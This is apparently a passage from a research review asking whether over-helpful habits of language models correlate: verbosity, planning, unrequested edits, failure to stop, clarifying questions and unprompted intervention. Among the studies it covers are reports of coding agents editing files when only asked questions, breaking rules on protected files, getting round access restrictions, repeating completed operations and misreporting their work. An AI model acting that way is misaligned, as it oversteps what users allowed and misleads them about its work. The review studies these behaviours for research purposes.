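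Contreras also reports correlations between the factors, as estimated by the factor analysis. Verbosity correlates at .16 with Responsiveness and .38 with Deference. The first would weakly suggest that models that describe themselves as wordy also deny stopping early. But the individual models' scores give about −.24 and −.20 for the same two pairs, and without GPT-5.4 Nano the correlation between Verbosity and Responsiveness is about −.56. The two kinds of correlation need not match exactly, but they shouldn't usually have opposite signs. Directions are easy to get wrong in a questionnaire like this, and he corrected an earlier version of the paper that had mixed items running in opposite directions. Neither set of correlations can safely be used to decide whether the habits go together.

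The placement of the statement about headings among the Deference statements is no more informative, since it may show only that using headings sounds like good practice. Most of the other statements in the group describe creditable behaviour, such as matching an answer's length to the question and correcting errors directly. When the answers are rescored as agreement, every model's average on the Deference statements is between 4.02 and 4.99. The models all agreed, and differed mainly in how often they chose "strongly agree" over "agree".

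Models' answers also depend on the question format. Contreras compared the direct statements with the scenario items on the same twelve kinds of behaviour and found that the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with a mean correlation of −.07. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, this would count as a failure to measure the same thing by two methods, which is checked before asking whether the habits are related.

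In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) avoid agreement scales by having 22 models place themselves between opposite descriptions such as "obedient" and "rebellious". A model can't endorse both ends of such a scale, though it could still favour one side. But the descriptions concern general character and are too broad to show much about offers or headings.

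### Self-description against behaviour

To compare what the models said with what they did, Contreras sent each model 20 ordinary prompts five times and collected 2,500 replies. The prompts included a question about the fall of the Roman Empire, a plan to boil an expensive steak and a request for a Mother's Day card. He recruited 151 people to rate 300 of the replies on one statement per factor. The statement for Verbosity was that the AI gave more information than the user asked for.

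The correlation between a model's self-description and its human ratings averaged .09 across the five factors (95% interval −.07 to .18). Noise in the ratings explains only part of this weak correlation. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, but its correlation with self-description was −.14 (−.49 to .16). Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

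Verbosity had the highest correlation between self-description and behaviour, at .40, but its interval runs from −.18 to .70. Correcting for unreliable ratings raises the estimate to .71, with correspondingly more uncertainty. When Contreras computed the correlation separately for each prompt, it averaged .22 and was positive on 13 of the 20 prompts, which is some evidence that self-described wordiness reflects actual wordiness.

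Much of the published .40 correlation between self-reported and human-rated Verbosity may come from one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, which scored lowest on both. The correlation calculated from the printed scores for individual models is .35, and it falls to about .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. When Contreras removed one developer at a time, the correlation never fell below .20. In either case, the questionnaire may identify an unusually terse model without being able to rank the rest.

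He also used a program to count features of all 2,500 replies. The count of offers covers phrases such as "would you like", "let me know" and "feel free to". The next table gives the correlations across the 25 models, with 95% intervals. The last column is for ratings by three language model judges, which used the same statement as the human raters.

| | Self-reported Verbosity | Human rating of Verbosity | Judges' rating of Verbosity |
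|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | .12 (−.23 to .47) | .44 (.08 to .73) | .87 (.79 to .96) |
| Disclaimers | .26 (−.41 to .61) | .41 (.01 to .63) | .48 (.11 to .73) |
| Offers | .35 (.01 to .64) | .18 (−.23 to .54) | .17 (−.30 to .51) |

Self-reported Verbosity poorly predicts how much a model writes. It predicts offers slightly better, but the interval only just excludes zero and Contreras did not correct for testing several measures. At least three of the 19 Verbosity statements are about offering more, so there may be a real but weak connection between models saying they make offers and actually making them.

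The other two scales were no better at predicting behaviour. Models that scored high on Responsiveness, because they rejected the statements about brevity and stopping, tended to write somewhat shorter replies (−.26) with fewer offers (−.22). Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero with 25 models, but both are negative when the scale should predict longer replies and more offers. Deference, which includes the statement about headings, correlated at −.09 with the density of headings, lists, bold text and code blocks.

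Some of these comparisons may have measured something different from the questionnaire. For Responsiveness, people rated whether the reply addressed the user's specific situation, but the statements on that factor are largely about brevity, scope and following instructions, so even an accurate self-description could fail to match the ratings. This is much less of a problem for Verbosity, where the rating and the statements match fairly well. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also reduced the mismatch by turning each self-report statement into scenarios that tested the same preference. Across 25 models and four personality traits, self-reports still often failed to predict how the models ranked in behaviour.

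The gap between self-reports and behaviour might narrow under better test conditions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that earlier work established the gap without explaining it, and sets out to test whether self-reports predict behaviour better when the questions are specific and the model answers and acts in the same session. Contreras used broad scales and collected the answers and the replies in separate conversations. For now, counting a model's offers is a better way to find out whether it makes too many than asking it.

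The developer also should not check a questionnaire only against other language models' ratings. Self-reported Responsiveness correlated at .53 (.32 to .72) with the model judges' ratings but only .18 (−.21 to .46) with human ratings. It still correlated with the model judges' ratings after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. He suggests that models may have learned a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which would affect both how they describe themselves and how they judge other models.

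### What the counts suggest

The text counts don't depend on anyone's self-description, so they bear more directly on whether the habits go together. Contreras reports how each count relates to the ratings and the questionnaire, but not how the counts relate to one another. Some limits follow from the correlations he does report. If words and offers correlate with the judges' Verbosity ratings at $a$ and $b$, their correlation with each other must lie within

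$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

With $a = .87$ and $b = .17$, the correlation between the number of words a model wrote and the number of offers it made can range from −.34 to .63. In this sample, the two therefore can't be almost perfectly correlated, but a moderate positive correlation or none at all is still possible. Sampling error widens the range further, because $a$ and $b$ both come from only 25 models.

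Even an exact correlation would be based on how much of each behaviour the models produced, not how much was excessive. An offer to revise a Mother's Day card may be welcome, and advice about magic mushrooms and depression should probably carry a disclaimer. Only a few of the 20 prompts are short factual questions, such as how many litter boxes two cats need. Contreras has released the replies and the code for the counts, so other researchers could correlate words, offers and formatting on those questions alone without running any new models.

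## Patterns in records of agents at work

The log of an agent's run records behaviour more directly than a questionnaire does. It contains the agent's messages, any visible reasoning, the tools it used and the results. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 such logs from 21 public benchmarks, on tasks that include fixing software, answering research questions and browsing the web. They discarded unusable runs, kept at most 30 from each combination of model, task and harness, and analysed the remaining 27,803, which covered 80 models and 50 harnesses. Of the five habits, they directly measured only planning. They counted how often agents planned but did not assess whether the task needed it.

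### From logs to factors

A step in a log is a single output of the model, including any reasoning, message and tool calls. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, picked out up to three short quotations from each of 947,383 steps and labelled the behaviour each one showed. The labels come from a scheme in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The scheme has ten groups, including planning (deciding what to do next), reasoning (analysing information the agent already has) and executing (carrying out an action). If an agent writes "The build failed because there's no compiler. I'll install one", the first sentence is probably reasoning and the second planning.

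Zhao and colleagues used these labels to calculate 211 features of each run: how often each kind of behaviour occurs, which kinds occur in the same step, which follow which, and where in the run they occur. They took another 107 features from the agent's wording. They first deleted code, file paths, web addresses and formatting marks. They then used LIWC-22, a program that sorts words into categories such as pronouns or polite expressions, mainly to find the percentage of words in each category.

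To estimate the task and harness offsets that they subtract, they fitted for each feature the model

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the feature's value in run $i$, $\mu$ a constant, $e_i$ the remaining variation, and the other terms the effects of the task, the harness and the model. The model effect has to be in the equation even though they don't subtract it. Without it, a harness that mostly ran one talkative model would itself look talkative, and the subtraction would remove part of what they wanted to measure.

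Three filters reduced the 318 features to 79. A feature had to be reliable within a task, which left 179. It also had to rank models fairly consistently across different kinds of task, which left 118. Finally, at least a tenth of its variance had to lie between models. The share of an agent's labelled behaviour that is planning passed all three filters easily. Its reliability was .96, its average correlation between kinds of task was .52, and 24% of its variance was between models. Planning is therefore a fairly stable habit of particular models, although about three-quarters of the variation is between runs of the same model.

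Factor analysis of the remaining features gave two factors for actions and four for wording. The last two columns of the table give each factor's correlation, across models, with release date and with average task success.

| Factor | An agent with a high score | Release date | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | .42 | .38 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | −.24 | .06 |
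| Talkative | Writes in full sentences | −.36 | .00 |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | −.68 | −.31 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with positive interjections | −.53 | −.20 |
| Absolutist | Often writes "not", "never" or "always" | −.06 | −.11 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 score highest on the planful factor, and GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini score lowest. The feature that loads most strongly on this factor, at .90, is how often a plan follows an evaluation. A high score therefore means returning to the plan repeatedly. An agent that writes one long plan and then runs a batch of commands would score low, even if the task needed no plan.

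A deliberate agent returns to analysis after each action, while a low-scoring one moves from one tool call to the next with little comment. Varimax keeps the planful and deliberate factors uncorrelated, but the behaviours behind them correlate. The share of planning loads .78 on planful and .53 on deliberate, and the share of reasoning loads .30 on planful and .95 on deliberate. Because the factors are uncorrelated, the implied correlation between the two shares is .78 × .30 + .53 × .95, or about .74. Models that plan more also tend to reason more, and an oblique rotation might well have shown planful and deliberate as two related tendencies.

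The name "talkative" is misleading for readers interested in over-helpful behaviour, because the score measures the percentage of function words such as "the", "it" and "is", not length. Two agents that write in the same style get the same score even if one writes ten times as much. GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models score highest, while agents that write terse notes full of numbers and technical terms score lowest. Newer models score lower, but that doesn't show that they write less.

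An energetic agent writes things like "let me check" and "Great, I can see". The Claude models from 4.0 to 4.5 score high on this trait, and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 are among the lowest. The trait is probably the closest to what users would call eagerness, but it describes only tone, since an agent can cheerfully announce every check and still do exactly what the user asked.

### Planning, success and newer models

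Newer models plan more but are less energetic and less talkative. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work rewards planning and terseness over a conversational style, though they did not test this. If a general eagerness caused both constant planning and an enthusiastic tone, the two should have risen or fallen together across model generations.

Planfulness is also the only factor that correlates with greater task success, so frequent planning is not in itself excessive. But the correlation of .38 doesn't show that planning causes success. Newer models may both plan more and solve more tasks because they are better trained, and the success scores are raw averages over different mixtures of tasks.

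### Relations the analysis could have missed

Because Zhao and colleagues analysed actions and wording separately, their analysis could not have found a general factor spanning both. They don't report how the action factors relate to the wording factors, but they print all six scores for 78 models, and I don't see a general factor in the correlations I calculated from them. Planful correlates at about .33 with talkative, −.06 with energetic and −.50 with responsible. Much of the correlation with talkative comes from OpenAI's 18 models, most of which plan little and write tersely. Without them, it falls to about .12, and the correlation with energetic becomes −.35. Deliberate correlates at .02 with energetic and .60 with talkative, though the correlation with talkative falls to about .30 without six older models such as GPT-4o.

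The scores are noisy, however. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to appear twice in the table, once under its plain name and once with a release date. The two entries differ by about 0.7 standard deviations on both "planful" and "energetic", and by 3.0 on "absolutist".

The step labels are a bigger worry. A person who labelled 56 of the steps found planning in 11, while GPT-OSS-120B found it in 22. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .22 for planning and .30 over all groups. Consistent mistakes would not average out over thousands of steps as random ones would. If the labelling model counts every "let me check the file" as a plan, planful partly measures a way of talking. Energetic rises with such phrases, but its correlation with planful is −.06, which suggests that this effect is not large.

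The logs also omit plans made in hidden reasoning, which might explain why o3 and o4-mini score so low. But GPT-4.1, which has no hidden reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning anyone can read, also score well below average.

The analysis does not measure the other four habits. Gao and colleagues' scheme groups questions to the user under "grounding", together with exchanges with tools, other agents and the environment, and puts delivery of the final answer under "executing". GPT-OSS-120B also assigned finer labels, but Zhao and colleagues built their features from the ten broad groups. No feature marks when the task was complete, so necessary work late in a run looks the same as needless continuation. The deleted formatting marks included those for headings and lists, so heavy structuring cannot be measured.

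### When extra planning is wasted

To show that planning is excessive, a researcher has to compare results with and without it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) comes close by comparing prompting strategies and agent designs on problems that take between 2 and 30 actions to solve. For the four models tested, the most expensive strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. However, the researchers imposed these strategies and the models still failed most of the problems, so the results show ineffective planning rather than a model choosing to plan a task too simple to need it. The agents also rarely recognised impossible problems, and kept working on them.

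The right kind of planning depends on the task too. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), searching among alternative plans worked best on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, while breaking the work into a hierarchy worked best on software problems. Models did not reliably pick the best method. Counting planning steps can't show whether an agent plans too much or plans in the wrong way.

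Planning can also enlarge the task. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tests a coding agent while a reviewer and a critic question its work. In one example, the agent had to add one argument to a file-writing class, which it did in 24 lines without the extra discussion. When the discussion was included, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called another function separately, and the agent added that function, removed an existing setting and failed the tests. In this single case, the planning directly caused the unrequested work.

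### Doing more than the task asked

Unrequested work is easiest to measure when the smallest adequate change is known in advance. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short programs and asked models to fix them. If $C$ is the broken program, $G$ the known fix and $M$ the model's version, the excess is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C),$$

where $d$ counts the tokens that have to change to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. For one bug that needed a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60.

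The average excess was .195, about a fifth of the program. When the request also told models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the excess fell to .131 and slightly more of the fixes worked. Some of the excess is therefore default behaviour that models drop when told to. Letting models reason first had no consistent effect, which is evidence against the idea that more thinking generally leads to more rewriting. Claude Opus 4.7 had a high success rate and made small edits, while GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort had an excess more than four times as large.

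On larger jobs, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is excessive. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They removed one block at a time from the finished changes, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in Python projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. But 61% of the extra edits were to test files, which a reviewer may welcome, and 13% were documentation.

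About 11% of the agents' blocks of code were unneeded, slightly less than in the developers' own changes. Under a stricter check that also compares how the program behaves, the agents' unneeded share was 4.5 percentage points higher than the developers'. So it isn't clear that coding agents over-edit more than people do, but they clearly differ from one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34, though their success rates were nearly the same.

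An agent can also act when the user wanted only information. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions short and had a language model continue them in the role of the user. In one scenario, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. DeepSeek V4 Pro, asked how feasible a change would be, made the change and reported that it was feasible. Some flagged edits affected only comments or documents, so the rates would be lower if only changes to working code counted.

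Lim and Neo also tested whether agents would get round two kinds of access restriction, and a different model had the highest rate in each of the three scenarios. This is only weak evidence for separable tendencies, because the differences between models in two of the scenarios could be due to chance. The rates ranged from 1 to 6 in 100 in one and from 87 to 94 in 100 in the other. When the researchers added an explicit rule against changing protected files, two models stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. Kimi K3 therefore had the highest rate in both of the comparisons that clearly separate the models.

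Such rates depend heavily on the instructions and the harness. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if a test prompt lists what the agent may do, the agent can follow the list instead of inferring the limits of the task. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing the list raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0% to 17.1%. Rates were also much higher in harnesses that let agents act freely than in one that asks the user before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) found unrequested actions in 19.51% of tasks across 20 pairings of agent and model, but its scenarios were designed to elicit them, so the rate is probably lower in ordinary use.

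### Carrying on after the task is complete

Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote nearly all their unneeded code before their own tests first passed. The agents made their solutions too broad while writing them, so failing to stop in time explains little of the over-editing. In 3,031 runs the agent changed its work after all its tests had first passed, although in 97.3% of those runs the earlier version already solved the task. Stopping at that point would have removed only 2% of the blocks of code and raised the share that was needed from .700 to .710.

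*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines failure to stop in a way that researchers can apply to logs. An agent has missed the end of its task if it reasons or uses a tool after giving its final answer. The paper classes stopping before the task is complete as a separate fault. Its definition of failure to stop requires a recognisable final answer and doesn't cover an agent that delays its answer with needless work.

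In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of personal assistants over weeks of simulated time, agents tried 106 times to repeat operations the system had already accepted as complete. These attempts affected 69 assignments, of which 40 still counted as successes, so a success rate would not show much of the problem. Gemini accounted for 59 of the 69 assignments. In one run, the agent received confirmation on day 7, then reused the same authorisation on days 7, 9 and 13. The researchers treat this as a failure to track what is done, alongside the opposite error of abandoning a task after a temporary obstacle. An agent that tracks its work poorly could make both errors without being eager to help.

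An agent sometimes keeps working after its task is done because its harness has no explicit action for finishing. *LUMOS* (2026), which describes software that lets a model operate a computer, reports that a model asked to write text in Notepad may keep revising or adding to the text if it lacks such an action, so the software provides one. A comparison of how well models stop when a task is done would be misleading if only some of them had this action.

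### Whether these habits vary together

None of these studies measures planning, unrequested changes and failure to stop on the same models, but a few models appear in several of them, which allows a rough comparison. Kimi K3 is among the most planful models in Zhao and colleagues' data and the most likely to edit files when asked only a question. Yet it is among the least energetic. It left about as much unneeded code as human developers did, while 11 of the 18 models left significantly less.

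In Gemini, by contrast, over-editing and failure to stop may go together without frequent planning. Three Gemini Flash models were the only ones in Goel and colleagues' study to leave significantly more unneeded code than developers on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini also produced most of the repeated operations in *OptionWorld*. But five of the six Gemini models that Zhao and colleagues scored were below average on planfulness, and the sixth was barely above it. The studies used different versions and tasks, so this is a hypothesis to test by measuring all three behaviours on the same models.

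Real sessions give a little more evidence. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. They sorted the problems into seven forms, one of which concerns the limits of the agent's actions. Problems became less common overall, but the forms did not all decline at the same rate, and broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share. Most of the forms, however, are ordinary failures that have little to do with over-helpfulness.

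Some of the five habits may replace one another. An agent asked about slow code might answer and then offer to fix it, which is a proactive offer, or fix it without asking, which is an unrequested change. Training an agent to check first could reduce such changes while increasing questions and offers, so the habits could be negatively correlated even if the same disposition to be useful caused them. A log analysis would have to record both what the agent did and what it offered to do.

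## Tests of single habits in chat

In a chat test, the researcher writes the request and knows roughly what would satisfy it, so excessive help is easier to judge than in an agent's log. But most chat tests measure only one habit, so comparing two habits means finding models that appear in tests of both, and there are usually only four or five.

### Excess length and type of request

Borisov and colleagues built their benchmark, YapBench, from 304 prompts for which a short reply is enough. Sixty contain too little to act on, such as "fix this", a row of punctuation marks or the number 42. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. The researchers sent each prompt on its own, without a system prompt. They scored each model by averaging its median excess length in the three categories, so a few very long replies could not dominate the score. GPT-5.2's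 medians of 190, 49.5 and 21 characters average 86.8.

The averages range from 22.7 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only .21 across 57 models, too small to distinguish from zero.

As with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 mini, the average does not show the large differences between types of request. The table gives median excess characters for six other models.

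| | Vague requests | Single facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 328 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 273 | 40 | 666.5 |

GPT-5 adds far less than GPT-4.1 when asked for facts or code, but about three times as much when the request is vague, so OpenAI's changes between the two models did not simply reduce one tendency. Claude Opus 4.5 adds about a twentieth as much as Sonnet 4.5 when asked for a line of code, but the two differ by less than a quarter on vague requests.

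The full ranking has 76 entries, 14 of which are second runs of a model with its reasoning mode on. Across the other 62, the rank correlation between excess on facts and excess on code is .57. Excess on vague requests correlates at .33 with excess on facts and .41 with excess on code. All three correlations are larger than chance would usually produce, so some models generally write more than others. But a model's rank on vague requests accounts for only about a tenth to a sixth of the variation in its rank on the other two. Since these are three measures of the same habit, a correlation between two different habits will depend a good deal on which requests the researcher uses to measure each.

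### Generic help in place of a question

Borisov and colleagues interpret the excess length of answers to the vague prompts as generic help given in place of a short question. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about chemistry, baseball, films and programming. When DeepSeek V3.2 received "1", its reasoning included the option of asking what the user meant, but ended with a plan to give facts about the number one because it was supposed to be helpful.

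If that interpretation is right, extra text is an alternative to clarifying questions, so a model that adds more text should ask fewer questions. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that an assistant which answers an unclear request without asking will either guess wrong or write a long generic answer, but does not test it.

YapBench does not test it either, because it does not record whether the model asked a clarifying question. Both replies above also end with a question. GPT-5.2 replied to the prompt "42" with a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, then invited the user to explain if they had meant mathematics, code or a riddle. YapBench counts most of that invitation as excess, although it is a clarifying question with some suggestions attached. A few of the vague prompts, such as "thanks", call for an acknowledgement rather than a question.

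*AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with unclear or missing details, estimates that clarifying a task's context would raise success by 8.1 percentage points. Where the context was ambiguous, clarification would also save about 7,700 tokens per run, probably because the agent would no longer have to find and compare possible sources. Supplying a missing goal would add about 17,800 tokens, because the agent could then finish work it had left undone. A question can therefore prevent needless work or lead to necessary work, and a measure of length alone would not distinguish the two kinds of work.

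### Asking too rarely and too often

When answering ordinary questions, chat models tend to ask for clarification too rarely. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions instead, even the Claude models, which requested clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt lowered the rate further.

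Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but do not show it. This may overstate their ability, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that gave every question that label would identify all the ambiguous ones. The prompt also asked for a direct answer, which probably discouraged the models from asking clarifying questions. The models were fairly old too, with none newer than GPT-4.1.

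Asking few clarifying questions is not always a fault. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people rarely ask when someone's wording is ambiguous, often because the speaker has left it vague to save time. Reasoning models asked more often than other models, and prompting the others to reason step by step narrowed the gap.

The number of questions a model asks is also a poor measure of their quality. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to work out which object a description referred to, and could ask for clarification. Qwen-7B asked less than 0.1% of the time. GPT-5-mini asked mainly about difficult items. When it could not ask, it got 71% of those items right, compared with 91% of all items. Only 42% of Qwen-72B's questions were relevant to the task.

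*LHAW* tests agents, but it is useful here because it counts both needless and missing questions for the same five models. The researchers deleted one or two details from tasks that agents could otherwise complete at least partly, and gave each agent a tool for questioning a simulated user. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that requires agents to use outside tools, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. A judge model then examined the runs that contained questions. It found needless questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's, and too few questions in 21% of GPT-5.2's runs and 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

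The other three models fall between these two on both measures, and the more often a model asked needlessly, the less often it asked too little. So the five seem to differ mainly in how readily they ask, less in how well they judge when a question would help. Instructions also affect how readily a model asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 runs, but only 124 when the researchers told it that the user was very busy, and 266 when they told it that the user was sitting there waiting to answer.

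How often a model asks also varies with the task. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of runs on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, but in only 11% on software repairs. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three of the models on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These rates are much lower than in *LHAW*, though the three models rank in the same order. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in fewer sessions, 3% compared with 11%.

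A single agent can also ask both too few questions and too many. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studies agents that turn ordinary requests into database queries. By default, the agents stopped asking questions while important details were still unclear. When told to ask ten questions, an agent asked an average of 4.8 about real ambiguities, 2.9 that did not matter and 1.8 that the user could not answer. A model can learn to be more selective. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a small trained model matched GPT-5's results on software tasks with 41% fewer questions.

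These studies also differ in whether the conversation continues after the model's first reply, which affects how they score a good question. *When and What to Ask* (2026) turns existing question sets into conversations in which the user leaves something out or confidently states something false. A judge can then assess the model's question and its eventual answer together, whereas a test that ends after one reply can count a useful question as a failure to answer.

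### Do the models that ask more also write more?

All five models in *LHAW* also appear in YapBench. If needless questions and excess text came from one disposition, models that did more of one should do more of the other. The table compares the two habits, using the MCP-Atlas figures for how often each model asked questions. The last column gives a share of only the runs that contained questions.

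| | Excess characters, vague requests | Excess characters, overall average | Runs with a question | Runs with needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 86.8 | 97% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 97 | 73% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 285 | 73% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 226 | 63% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 426.5 | 339.3 | 50% | 8% |

The models that asked more questions wrote less. Apart from the tie between the two Claude models, their ranking for excess on vague requests is the reverse of their ranking for asking questions. Needless questions have a rank correlation of −.90 with excess on vague requests and −.70 with the overall average.

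One would expect this if models either ask or fill the gap with text. But the result rests on five models from three companies, and chance would produce a rank correlation at least as strong as .90, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Models from the same company also have similar results, so the pattern could reflect three companies' training choices. The tests are quite different too. One sends a bare prompt to a chat model, while the other gives an agent a long task and a tool for asking questions. The comparison is better evidence against a strong positive relation between the two habits than for a negative one.

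*LHAW* also compared four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on the office tasks. The prompt that made it write an explicit plan led to the most questions, at 80% overall. The researchers suggest that planning reveals gaps in the instructions. This result and the finding that reasoning models ask more hint that planning could directly increase questions. However, the size of the effect is unclear, because GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs on the same benchmark in the main experiment.

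### Helping without being asked

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, tested whether models can hold back help. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, played a student and worked through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Four other models played the teacher and were given the correct solution. In the standard version, the teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait for more or send the one message it was allowed. In the full-information version, it saw all of the reasoning, the student's answer and whether the answer was right before it decided. The test is similar to a test of proactive offers, except that the teacher helps without offering first.

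Teachers intervened in 90% of the standard episodes, on average less than a fifth of the way through the student's reasoning. When they had full information, they intervened in 54% of episodes, and in under 3% of those where the student was right. The student failed 57% of the problems when working alone, so 54% is close to how often a teacher would intervene if it stepped in only when the student needed help.

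The drop to 54% rules out an urge to help regardless of need. The teachers had little information when they intervened because they did not wait for more, although waiting carried no penalty. This weakens the explanation that the 90% reflects a reasonable precaution by teachers that couldn't tell whether the student would succeed. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B usually intervened before they had seen 100 characters. In mathematics, where the student solved 70% of the problems alone, GPT-5.2 still intervened in 97% of episodes. On the debugging problems it intervened in every episode, even when the researchers told it "Only intervene if truly necessary" or when GPT-5.2 itself played the student.

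Gemini 3 Flash had the same choices but behaved differently, intervening in 37% of the mathematics episodes and in only 13% of those where the student was heading for the right answer. So the lack of information does not force a model to step in early. I think a low threshold for acting under uncertainty describes GPT-5.2 better than either an urge to help or a shortage of evidence.

The design probably raises the standard rate for some teachers. The student's reasoning often ran to 1,000 characters or more, which meant twenty or more decisions. A teacher that intervened at random with a probability of 10% at each of 20 steps would intervene in

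$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

of episodes. With full information it would decide only once. This can't explain the behaviour of GPT-5.2, which hardly waited at all, but it may explain part of the rate for DeepSeek V3.2, which waited longer. The prompt also told teachers to teach "effectively and efficiently", which could favour early help.

For comparison, Teo and colleagues recruited 50 people, assigned half to each version, and gave each person six brain teasers from a set of 30. In the standard version, people intervened in 74% of episodes and the models in 94%. People also waited until about three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, while models intervened after about a quarter. Waiting was easier for people than intervening, because they only had to press an arrow key instead of typing a message.

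With full information the comparison reversed, and people intervened in 79% of episodes and models in 71%. On the six teasers that the student solved alone, the models never intervened, but people did 40% of the time, sometimes to praise the student or point out a faulty step. The models intervened more than people only when it wasn't yet clear how the student would do, so they are not simply more eager to help.

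Having full information changed how often the models helped but barely changed how much of the solution they revealed. In the standard version, 59% of their messages contained the full solution or nearly all of it, compared with 61% when they had full information. The figures for people were 35% and 21%. A language model classified the messages, so the exact shares are uncertain. But how willing a model is to step in and how much help it gives seem to be partly separate, even within this one habit.

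All four teachers appear in YapBench, but they rank differently there than they do by how often they intervened. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B intervened most, at 99% and 100% averaged over the three kinds of problem, and had the least excess length. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 intervened less, at 69% and 91%, and had more excess length. The rank correlation is −.60, but four models are too few for that to mean much.

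Only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash appear in all three of YapBench, *LHAW* and the teaching test. GPT-5.2 asked more questions and intervened more, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote more excess text. That would fit a division between habits that engage the user and habits that add material to a reply. With only two models, though, two unrelated tests would rank them in the same order half the time by chance.

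### Long reasoning and heavy structuring

A model can also do too much before it replies. Borisov and colleagues print several hundred words of reasoning that Olmo 3.1 32B Think produced in response to the prompt "1". The reasoning returned repeatedly to what the user might want, and the model then replied with a greeting and an offer to answer questions. YapBench leaves out separately reported reasoning, so it would record little excess for this short reply.

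More reasoning did not usually lead to longer replies. In ten of the 14 pairs that compare a model with its reasoning mode on and off, the average excess changed by less than a tenth. It fell by about half for DeepSeek V3.2 and tripled for Qwen-Plus. The setting may have little or no effect on some of the models whose results barely changed, but there is still no sign that longer reasoning generally comes with longer replies.

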